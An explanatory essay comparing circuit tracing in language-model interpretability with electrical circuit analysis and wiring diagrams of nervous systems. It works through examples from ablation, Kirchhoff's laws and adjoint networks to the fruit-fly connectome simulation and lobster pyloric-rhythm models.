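# Circuit tracing in neural networks and its likeness to electrical circuit analysis

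## What circuit tracing is, and how a neural network computes

Circuit tracing explains a neural network's output by following which of the network's internal parts influenced which others. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that internal features for Texas, a word not in the prompt, become active as the model computes this answer. When they suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

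Drawing such chains is one branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers need this study because a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's numbers. Engineers write the procedure, which adjusts the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) in small steps until the outputs improve. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone with the finished network's files can print every number in it, but the printout doesn't explain how the network produces its behaviour.

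Two questions recur in this subject: where the idea of a circuit inside a neural network came from, and the harder question of when a traced circuit explains a behaviour. The field took from engineering the picture of a device as parts joined by connections of definite strength, and the aim of reverse engineering. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The field took from biology the ideas of the feature detector, the wiring diagram and the recurring circuit motif. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges this influence when it presents its work as a "cellular biology of deep learning".

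### A single neuron

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a learned number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The total before the ReLU is its pre-activation. (Many networks also add a constant to the total, which makes no difference to anything below.)

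Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −4. When the inputs are 3 and 1, they contribute 2 × 3 = +6 and −4 × 1 = −4. The total is 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron outputs 2. Researchers borrow terms from neuroscience and say that the positive weight excites the neuron and the negative one inhibits it.

If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the contributions become +6 and −8, the total is −2, and the output is 0. The first input still contributes +6 to the total, but a small increase in it no longer changes the output, whereas before it raised the output by twice as much. So an input's effect on the output, measured at one set of input values, need not hold at another. This neuron's output responds to its inputs only while the first is more than twice the second.

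Tracing is the same bookkeeping over several layers. Suppose the neuron feeds a second one through a weight of 3, and the second has no other inputs. At inputs 3 and 1, the second neuron receives 3 × 2 = 6. This splits into 3 × 6 = +18 along the path from the first input and 3 × (−4) = −12 along the path from the second, which sum to exactly 6. At inputs 3 and 2, the same multiplication gives +18 and −24, which sum to −6, but the second neuron actually receives 0 because the first neuron outputs 0. Path strengths worked out at the first pair of inputs therefore give the wrong result at the second pair.

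Without the ReLU, one set of path strengths would serve for every input. Layers that only multiply and add collapse into one, because two matrices in a row equal a single matrix, their product. But such a network could compute only weighted sums, however many layers it had. The ReLU makes depth useful, but it also means that an exact linear account holds only near a given input. The 2025 method therefore treats one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) likens the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

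### The parts of a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a kind of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a learned table. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position.

The residual stream is a running total. Each layer multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to obtain its inputs, computes an output from them, and adds it back to the stream. Researchers call the multiplication "reading from" the stream and the addition "writing to" it. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream itself does no processing. Gaperon, the language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at every position.

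Each layer has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For the position it is working on, a head computes a set of attention weights over that position and all the earlier ones, numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. It then adds to the stream a weighted sum of what stands at those positions:

head output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W), summed over all positions j up to i

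Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and W is a learned matrix that belongs to the head. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on "Dallas" mostly carries over information from that position. The attention weights determine where the information comes from, and W determines which information moves and in what form. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head becomes a set of linear connections, as easy to trace as the +6 and −4 above. But the head computes new weights for each prompt, so an account that holds them fixed leaves out why the head attended where it did.

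The second stage is the MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer, which contains the neurons. It works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinearity, which is ReLU in some models and a different curve in others, to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron with an activation of 2 adds twice its output vector, and a neuron at 0 adds nothing. Elhage and colleagues say a single MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Looking at the stream directly shows all their outputs added together.

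After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The final position is used because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so if the logit for "Austin" is 2 higher than the logit for "Dallas", "Austin" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

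The equations for the small one-layer transformer in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) fill only six lines: one to look up the tokens, two for attention, two for the MLP layer and one for the logits. A model as deep as Gaperon repeats the middle four lines 32 times, with a few refinements and different learned numbers each time.

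One consequence of all this addition matters a good deal for tracing. Since every part adds its output to the stream, and the last matrix only multiplies and adds, each logit is itself a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

logits = (token vector) U + Σ (attention head outputs) U + Σ (MLP layer outputs) U

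where U is the last matrix and all the vectors are those at the final position. One can read off, for any prompt, how much each head and each MLP layer directly added to the score for "Austin". There is a wrinkle, in that transformers also rescale the stream at several points to keep its size steady, and the sum comes out exactly only if one treats the scale as a constant. The larger limit is that the terms are direct contributions. If a head in layer 20 raised the score for "Austin" because of something that an MLP layer wrote in layer 5, the sum credits the head and gives no hint of the earlier cause. To find that cause one has to go back into the network, which is the work of circuit tracing.

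### Features and circuits

Neurons would be the natural units for such a search if each stood for one thing, and some do. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges in a particular orientation, and gave seven separate arguments for this interpretation. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and its connections are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

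Researchers would rather analyze features than neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction gives each neuron a weight. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the feature's own activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The direction (1, 0) corresponds to the first neuron alone. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are active at once. This is called feature superposition, and it is unrelated to the superposition theorem of electrical circuits. Many researchers think it is a main reason why polysemantic neurons exist. It also means that researchers have to search for the features' directions, and different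 methods find different ones. Lindsey and colleagues, whose whole analysis rests on features, concede that the notion "remains fuzzy".

A circuit is a part of a neural network, drawn as nodes and weighted connections, that is said to carry out a particular computation. Researchers identify circuits on different grounds. For Olah and colleagues, the nodes are neurons or directions, and the connections are the network's own weights between adjacent layers, so the circuit is the same for every input. In the attribution graphs of 2025, a connection is a weight multiplied by the activation that one prompt produces. In the worked neuron, for example, the second weight is always −4, but the second input contributes −4 in one case and −8 in the other. A third approach, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) follows, starts from a behaviour and looks for the subgraph responsible for it by interfering with the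 network and measuring the effect on the output. These three procedures are not guaranteed to pick out the same parts. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

### Ablation

The most common way to intervene on a network is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part of it to see what changes. The next layer still needs a number to multiply, so researchers replace the part's value, usually with zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input (resampling).

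The choice matters even for the neuron with weights 2 and −4, which outputs 2 when its inputs are 3 and 1. We now ablate the first input, which we assume averages 2.5 over a dataset and is 4 on the example used for resampling.

| Stand-in for the first input | Total | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the input stays at 3) | +2 | 2 | |
| Zero | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Average, 2.5 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
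| Resampled value, 4 | +4 | 4 | +2 |

By the first test, the input accounts for the neuron's entire output; by the second, it accounts for half; and by the third, it was holding the output down. None of the changes equals the +6 that the input contributed to the total. The results are all correct, but they measure different things. Setting the input to zero shows what the neuron does without any signal from that input, using the average shows what this particular value adds beyond the usual one, and resampling shows what switching to one other example would do.

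The same ambiguity affects conclusions about full-sized networks. A standard check on a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. *CircuitKIT* warns that the result depends on the kind of ablation, so much that a different choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds two more choices that researchers often leave unstated: how they measure the change (as a probability, a difference between logits or a rate of correct answers) and which data supply the averages or substitute values. Setting a part to zero has a further drawback, because the part may never take that value in normal operation, and later layers then receive inputs unlike those they received in training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that resampling avoids this problem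 but requires a suitable second example for each prompt.

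## How engineers analyse an electrical circuit

Circuit tracing took its idea of connected parts from electrical engineering. Electrical engineers usually have a schematic, a diagram that shows every component, its value and what it connects to. From the schematic alone, they can calculate the voltage at every point and the current through every component before anyone builds the device.

Three laws are enough to analyse a circuit of resistors and voltage sources. Ohm's law gives the current through a resistor as the voltage across it divided by its resistance, so 1 volt (V) across 1 kilohm (kΩ) drives 1 milliamp (mA). The other two laws, which the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff described in 1845, apply to the connections between components. Under Kirchhoff's current law, the current flowing into any junction equals the current flowing out. Under his voltage law, the rises and falls in voltage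 around any closed loop add up to zero.

Counting the unknowns and equations shows why these laws suffice. Each component has an unknown voltage and an unknown current, so b components have 2b unknowns. The components' own laws give b equations. If the circuit has n junctions, the current law gives n − 1 independent equations and the voltage law gives b − n + 1, which add up to another b. There are then as many equations as unknowns, and for ordinary resistors and sources they have one solution, which an engineer can find without knowing what the device is for.

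### Superposition and loading

Suppose a 10 V source and a 4 V source each feed the same junction through a 1 kΩ resistor, and a third 1 kΩ resistor joins the junction to ground, the point that engineers count as 0 V. If the junction sits at v volts, the current law gives (in milliamps)

(10 − v) + (4 − v) = v

so 3v = 14, and v is 4.67 V.

The superposition theorem lets an engineer divide this voltage between the sources. In a linear circuit, the response to several sources is the sum of the responses to each one alone, with the other voltage sources set to 0 V. The 10 V source alone puts the junction at 10/3 V, or about 3.33 V, and the 4 V source alone puts it at 4/3 V, or about 1.33 V. The division is exact, and neither share depends on the other source's voltage, so raising the first source from 10 V to 20 V always adds another 3.33 V at the junction.

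The shares depend on everything else in the circuit. If an instrument connected to measure the junction's voltage acts as another 1 kΩ resistor to ground, the right-hand side of the equation becomes 2v. The junction falls to 3.5 V, of which the sources now contribute 2.5 V and 1 V, even though neither the sources nor the resistors in front of them have changed. Engineers call this effect loading. Any instrument that measures a voltage this way draws some current, which changes the voltage. A good voltmeter has a very high resistance to limit this effect. At 1,000 kΩ, it would lower this junction by less than 2 millivolts (mV). Loading also occurs inside a device, where each stage of the circuit can draw current from the one before it. An engineer therefore can't work out two stages separately and multiply the results unless the second draws very little current from the first.

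### Linearising about an operating point

Superposition needs linear components, and many useful components are nonlinear. The current through a diode, which conducts well in one direction only, grows exponentially with the voltage across it:

I = I₀ e^(V/V_T)

where I₀ is a constant of the particular diode and V_T, the thermal voltage, is about 25 mV at room temperature. (The formula is a good approximation while the diode conducts.)

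Engineers deal with this by choosing an operating point, the steady state around which the signals vary, and replacing the curve with its tangent there. At 1 mA, the tangent has a slope of 1 mA per 25 mV, so for small changes the diode behaves like a 25 Ω resistor and the tools for linear circuits apply again.

| Change in voltage | Change in current, linear model | Change in current, exponential formula |
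|---|---|---|
| +1 mV | +0.04 mA | +0.04 mA |
| +5 mV | +0.20 mA | +0.22 mA |
| +25 mV | +1.00 mA | +1.72 mA |
| −25 mV | −1.00 mA | −0.63 mA |

In the linear model, the current falls to zero at −25 mV, but in fact over a third of it still flows. The slope also applies only at this operating point, and at 2 mA it is twice as steep.

Large signals also make it harder to attribute the added current to each signal. A 25 mV signal acting alone adds 1.72 mA, but two such signals acting together add 6.39 mA, which is 2.95 mA more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra current exists only because both signals are present, and no circuit law determines how to divide it between them.

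### Signal-flow graphs

A schematic shows which components are connected, but the reader must work out which quantities drive which. Signal-flow graphs, which Claude Shannon invented in 1942, show this directly. Mason (1953) set out their general properties in *Feedback Theory*. The graph's nodes are variables, such as voltages and currents. Each branch carries a signal in one direction and multiplies it by a number called the branch's gain. Each node adds its incoming signals and sends the sum along every outgoing branch.

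The gain of a path is the product of the gains along it. If the graph has no loops, the total gain from a source to an output is the sum of the gains of all the paths between them. For example, if x reaches z directly with a gain of −1, and also through y with gains of 2 and 3, the total gain from x to z is −1 + (2 × 3) = 5.

Loops need a correction. If a node's signal x returns to it multiplied by g, then x = (signal from outside) + gx, so x equals the outside signal divided by 1 − g. Mason also derives this by adding the signal that goes straight through, the signal that goes round the loop once, then twice and so on, which gives the series 1 + g + g² + … .

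In the circuit with two sources, for example, let i₁ and i₂ be the currents from the sources, in milliamps. Then i₁ = 10 − v, i₂ = 4 − v and v = i₁ + i₂. The first source reaches v by a single path of gain 1, but v also feeds back to itself through each current with a gain of −1, so g = −2. The total gain is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, so the first source's 10 V again contributes 3.33 V. The series 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + … does not converge, but the formula is still correct, as it is for every g except 1, so one shouldn't take the picture of a signal repeatedly travelling round the loop too literally.

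Since branches run one way, drawing an extra branch from v to a meter does not change v. To include loading in the graph, an engineer must add it explicitly, here by writing v = 0.5(i₁ + i₂) for the two resistors to ground. The gain is then one quarter, and the junction voltage is 3.5 V.

Mason describes building a graph as "tracing a succession of causes and effects" through the physical system. The engineer can do this in more than one way, and Mason gives no rule for choosing the best one. One of his examples is a vacuum-tube amplifier. The voltage on an electrode called the grid controls a current at the output, and another component connects the output back to the grid. Mason splits the grid voltage into two nodes, the actual voltage and a copy that drives the tube's current, and then draws three different graphs of the same amplifier.

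All three graphs have an overall gain of −8/7, but their internal branches differ. With Mason's component values, the branch from the copy to the output has a gain of about −11.1 in one graph and −8.6 in another. The first value is the effect of the tube's current when the input voltage stays at zero and the actual grid voltage can vary. The second is the effect when the actual grid voltage stays at zero. Both values are correct, because the strength of a single link depends on what the analyst holds fixed while measuring it, even in a linear circuit with a complete schematic.

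### Adjoint networks

An engineer improving a design wants to know how much each component affects the output. The obvious method is to change one component at a time slightly and solve the circuit again, which takes a thousand extra solutions for a thousand components. In *Automated Network Design*, Director and Rohrer (1969) showed how to find all these effects by solving just one extra network, an "adjoint" network with the same wiring as the original. They relied on Tellegen's theorem, which applies to any two networks with the same wiring, whatever their components. Multiplying the voltage across each branch of one network by the current through the matching branch of the other gives products that add up to zero. In *The Generalized Adjoint Network and Network Sensitivities*, Director and Rohrer (1969) derived adjoint networks for a very broad class of components.

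For a network of resistors, the adjoint is the same network with its sources set to zero and one unit of current fed in at the output. In the circuit with two sources, 1 mA fed into the junction flows through three 1 kΩ resistors in parallel and raises the junction to 0.33 V. Strengthening a resistor's connection means raising its conductance, which is 1 divided by its resistance, so a 1 kΩ resistor has a conductance of 1 millisiemens (mS). The effect of strengthening a connection is minus the product of the voltages across the resistor in the original network and in the adjoint.

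| Resistor | Voltage across it, original | Voltage across it, adjoint | Effect on the junction, per mS |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the 10 V source | −5.33 V | 0.33 V | +1.78 V |
| To the 4 V source | +0.67 V | 0.33 V | −0.22 V |
| To ground | +4.67 V | 0.33 V | −1.56 V |

In the middle row, the 4 V source contributes +1.33 V to the junction by superposition. Strengthening the connection to that source nevertheless lowers the junction's voltage, because the junction is already above 4 V. Setting the source to zero lowers the junction from 4.67 V to 3.33 V, while cutting the wire to the source raises it to 5 V. The sign of the source's contribution therefore depends on whether one measures it by setting the source to zero or by removing its connection.

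Bandler and Seviora (1970) point out in *Computation of Sensitivities for Optimal Design of Microwave Networks* that the same two solutions also cover components the circuit doesn't yet contain. The instrument from the loading example would sit between the junction and ground, so by the last row, adding its 1 mS should lower the junction voltage by 1.56 V. The actual fall was 1.17 V. The circuit is linear in its source voltages but not in its component values, so each calculated effect is a slope, like that of the diode's curve, and is reliable only for small changes.

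According to Cheng's UC San Diego course slides, *Sensitivity Analysis by Adjoint Network*, the adjoint method handles many possible changes with one simulation, but only for a single output. The direct method needs one simulation per change but can track several outputs at once. The adjoint solution also gives the gain from every source to its output, as lecture notes from IIT Madras show in an example with two sources. In the circuit above, a third of the injected milliamp leaves through each source's resistor, which matches the gain of one third from each source.

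Tellegen's theorem turned out to be unnecessary, because differentiating the circuit's equations directly leads to exactly the same algorithm, as Valtonen (1977) showed in *Equivalence in sensitivity calculation between direct differentiation and the method based on Tellegen's theorem*. The algorithm saves work by calculating backwards from one output to everything that could affect it. Backpropagation uses the same order to compute the adjustments that train a neural network.

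### Relay circuits as logic

In some circuits the exact voltages hardly matter. A relay is a switch operated by an electric current, and the telephone exchanges of the 1930s depended on complex networks of them. Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, treated such a network as a statement in logic. He gave each path between two terminals a "hindrance", which is 0 if the path is closed, so that current can flow, and 1 if it is open. Addition stands for connecting two paths in series, and multiplication for connecting them in parallel. Two open switches in series still make an open path, so 1 + 1 = 1. W′ stands for a contact that is open when W is closed and closed when W is open. This algebra matches the logic of true and false propositions, where addition means "or" and multiplication means "and".

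An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit on paper. In W + W′X, for instance, the W′ contact is superfluous. If W is open the whole path is open anyway, and if W is closed then W′ is open, which leaves X to decide. So W + W′X = W + X. Shannon applies such steps to a circuit of thirteen contacts,

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

and reduces it to six, W + X + Y + ZS′V, which open and close the path under exactly the same conditions.

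Engineers were slow to adopt the algebra. Bullynck (2019) reports in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* that it was at first usable in only a few situations, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how.

### Recovering an unknown schematic

All these methods start from a known schematic. Inferring a schematic from a device's behaviour is a different problem, and in general it has many solutions. By Thévenin's theorem, any network of voltage sources, current sources and linear resistors behaves, at a given pair of terminals, like one voltage source in series with one resistor. The circuit with two sources behaves at its junction like a 4.67 V source in series with 333 Ω. Connecting a 1 kΩ resistor to either the original circuit or this equivalent lowers the voltage to 3.5 V, and no other measurement at the junction alone can show how many sources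 lie behind it.

Someone who knows the wiring and can adjust both sources can find all three resistances from the gain of each source and one loading test. Without knowing the wiring, they could not identify the circuit uniquely, because two 500 Ω resistors in series would give the same measurements as the 1 kΩ resistor to ground.

Relay circuits have the same ambiguity. Shannon notes that designing a circuit with given characteristics has no unique solution, and he gives methods for finding any number of equivalent circuits. His thirteen-contact and six-contact circuits would give the same results in any test that operates the relays and checks whether current flows. An internal fault can make them behave differently. Suppose W, Y and Z are closed and X is open, so that neither circuit conducts. If the first X contact in each then sticks closed, the six-contact circuit conducts, but the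 thirteen-contact circuit stays open because it has a second X contact that still works.

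## Wiring diagrams of the nervous system and what they explain

The problem of the unknown schematic is hardest for neuroscientists, because nobody designed the brain and there is no diagram to look up. They spoke of circuits long before they could trace one completely. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist, drew neurons from many species in the decades around 1900. He deduced that signals travel from a neuron's branching dendrites to its cell body, then along a fibre called the axon to the next neuron, and he added small arrows to his drawings to show this direction. Sejnowski, in *The Brain as Circuit*, traces the idea of the brain as a circuit to these arrows.

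A drawing like Cajal's is closer to a signal-flow graph than to a schematic. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the branches of its axon, and having more targets does not reduce what each one receives. Kirchhoff's current law therefore does not constrain the arrows in the drawing.

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts expressed connections of this kind in logic, as Shannon had done for relays five years before. Their idealised neuron either fires or stays silent in each time step. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs were active in the previous step and no inhibitory input was. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of two makes the neuron an "and" and a threshold of one makes it an "or". An inhibitory input supplies "not". Networks of these neurons can compute any statement of propositional logic, and anyone who knows the wiring and the thresholds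 can work out everything such a network will do.

Real neurons are less simple. To describe one, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley (1952) used a circuit in the engineer's sense. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. In their equivalent circuit, the membrane is a capacitor, which stores charge, in parallel with three conducting paths: one for sodium ions, one for potassium ions and one for a small leak. Each path has a conductance g and a battery of voltage E, which stands for the tendency of the ions to flow from high concentration to low. Kirchhoff's current law then gives

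I = C dV/dt + g_Na (V − E_Na) + g_K (V − E_K) + g_L (V − E_L)

where I is the injected current, V is the voltage across the membrane and C is its capacitance. With constant conductances this would be a linear circuit, but the sodium and potassium conductances depend on V. A large enough rise in V increases the sodium conductance, which lets in positive charge and raises V further, and this runaway process starts the spike. The sodium conductance then shuts down, the potassium conductance grows, and V falls back. Hodgkin and Huxley measured how the conductances change with voltage, and from the equations they calculated a spike that closely matched the real one. Their circuit explains how a single neuron turns its inputs into spikes, which no map of the connections between neurons can show.

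David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel (1962) proposed wiring to explain what neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to. A "simple" cell responds to a bar or edge at one orientation and in one position. A "complex" cell also prefers one orientation, but it responds wherever the bar falls within a larger region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell adds up the outputs of earlier cells whose small round fields of view lie along a line, and that a complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position, so that any of them can make it fire. They inferred these connections from the cells' responses and had not traced them in the tissue.

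### Tuning curves, lesions and stimulation

Much of the evidence for schemes like this comes from tuning curves, which plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus. An experimenter would call a cell tuned to vertical if it fired 40 spikes a second for a vertical bar, 15 for a bar tilted by 20 degrees and 2 for a horizontal one. The curve is a correlation, so it shows that the cell's activity carries information about orientation, but not that the rest of the brain uses the cell to judge orientation.

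Finding out what a neuron does for the animal requires interfering with it. The oldest method is the lesion, in which an injury or an experimenter removes part of the nervous system. Physicians learned that damage to the motor cortex can paralyse an arm or a leg, depending on where it occurs, and such cases helped convince scientists that different areas have different functions. Sejnowski warns that knowing what goes wrong after an injury is far from knowing how the damaged area works. Ablation in artificial networks is the same kind of experiment, so the warning applies there too.

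A lesion tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour, while stimulating the neuron tests whether its activity is enough to start the behaviour. Biologists now often do both experiments with optogenetics. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. If either of two neurons can trigger a movement, stimulating either one will produce it, but silencing only one will not prevent it.

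### The worm and the fly

A connectome is a complete map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Anthropic compared its attribution graphs to this kind of "wiring diagram" in 2025. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* gives its size as 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The map has informed research on how the worm senses, moves, feeds and reproduces, but the Simons Foundation (2022) notes that it does not by itself explain the animal's more complex behaviour.

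The adult fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses (the contacts at which one neuron passes signals to another) between them. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and researchers and volunteers corrected the result. Other software located the synapses and predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which indicates whether it excites or inhibits its targets. More than half of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses do not appear in the map as links between two identified neurons.

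It is also a map of only one fly. Schlegel and colleagues, in *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, compared it with an earlier partial map and found that connections with more than ten synapses, or supplying over 1% of a neuron's input, were highly conserved. Connection strengths, however, varied a surprising amount, both within and between animals. One type of neuron in a centre for learning and memory was almost twice as numerous in the new map as in the old one.

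Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much of the fly's behaviour such a map can predict. They simulated about 127,400 neurons with the connections from the map and gave every neuron the same simple electrical model. It keeps the capacitor of Hodgkin and Huxley's circuit along with a single fixed resistor, and replaces the machinery of the spike with a rule that the neuron fires and resets whenever its voltage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the voltage v follows

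dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

where v_rest is −52 mV, T is the membrane's resistance times its capacitance (20 milliseconds here), and g is the input from other neurons. A spike that arrives through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 mV to g, one that arrives through an inhibitory synapse subtracts as much, and g then falls by about two thirds every 5 milliseconds.

The threshold is −45 mV, so a resting neuron must rise by 7 mV to fire. Because g fades before the membrane has time to charge, a spike through one synapse raises v by only about 0.04 mV. Reaching the threshold takes about 160 synapses active at the same moment, or fewer active repeatedly in quick succession. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts about 2.7 million connected pairs, leaving out the weakest connections, with an average of about 20 synapses per pair. A neuron in the simulation therefore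 usually needs several input neurons to fire together. Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust only the 0.275 mV, since the other numbers came from the map or from earlier measurements and models.

Shiu and colleagues mainly tested their simulation on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, its feeding organ, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they also shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in 1 simulation out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

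They then simulated stimulating and silencing neurons to find the ones in between. They found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could drive MN9 when stimulated, but only 14 of these reduced MN9's firing by at least a fifth when silenced. Silencing generally had its largest effects when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal has more alternative routes. Whether a neuron counts as necessary therefore depends partly on the input the experimenter chooses.

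The largest comparison with real flies covered 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that stimulating 11 of these types would make MN9 fire, and in the optogenetic screen, 10 of the 11 made flies extend the proboscis when stimulated, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, although a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding this screen.

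Some of the simulation's correct predictions were unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to stop it firing when the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, stimulating the Ir94e neurons also suppressed the response to a weak sugar solution but did not abolish the response to a strong one.

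In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same neuron, aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also connects to three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three in the simulation, the second group activated aBN1 too, although they had not yet tried this in a fly. As in a signal-flow graph, an indirect path can cancel the direct one, so the direct connection alone does not show the total effect.

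The failures point to what the map lacks. Stimulating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits another called Roundup, which helps to drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by releasing Roundup from Scapula's inhibition. In the simulation, however, every neuron is silent until something drives it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to reduce, just as inhibition cannot lower the output of a ReLU neuron already at zero. The model also got a type called Usnea wrong. Usnea may act through neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can reach neurons far from any synapse. The model leaves out neuropeptides, as well as gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons.

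### One rhythm from many circuits

Biologists had already encountered these omissions in a much smaller circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, whose 26 to 30 neurons move the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The connections between these neurons are well known. The circuit diagram in *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* marks the electrical contacts with the symbol for a resistor.

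Recordings alone were not enough to work out the connections. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen found nine possible circuits between three types of neuron that were all consistent with their recordings. They determined which circuit was correct by using light to inactivate neurons, singly and in pairs. An engineer who measures a box only at its terminals has the same difficulty, and can likewise resolve it by getting inside the box.

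Marder maintains that researchers cannot understand a circuit's dynamics without a connectivity diagram, but the diagram alone is not enough. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) lists what else matters: the dynamics of the individual neurons, the existence of parallel circuits, and neuromodulators, which are substances that change how neurons and synapses behave. The same neurons with the same connections can therefore produce different patterns at different times. In response, Diao, Elliott and colleagues also mapped the targets of neuromodulators in the network that controls a stage of moulting in flies (*Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, 2017).

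Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of such a circuit must be set. They simulated the part of the ganglion that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order every second or two. Their simplified circuit had seven synapses and one neuron for each group. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and each neuron five or six versions with different membrane properties, then ran all 20,250,000 combinations. They compared the results with the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, taken from recordings of 99 lobsters.

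About 4 million of the circuits fired in the correct order, and 452,516 of those, or 2.2% of all the circuits tested, also had all 15 features within the lobsters' range. These 452,516 circuits included every combination of the neuron versions and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength tested. One of those strengths was zero, so any one of the six could be missing. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits that differed from a chosen example by less than 10% in every feature. Within these groups, most of the synapses still varied over the whole range of strengths.

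Conversely, they showed that swapping one version of a neuron for another, with all the synapses held fixed, could turn a normal rhythm into an irregular one or silence two of the three neurons. So in this model, even a complete list of connections and their strengths does not determine what the circuit does.

The parameters matter, since almost 98% of the combinations failed, but they matter mostly in combination, with a few exceptions. The seventh synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. The period of the rhythm depended largely on one neuron, the pacemaker. An investigator could have learned both facts from the successful circuits alone, but could not have worked out the strength of most individual synapses from the rhythm.

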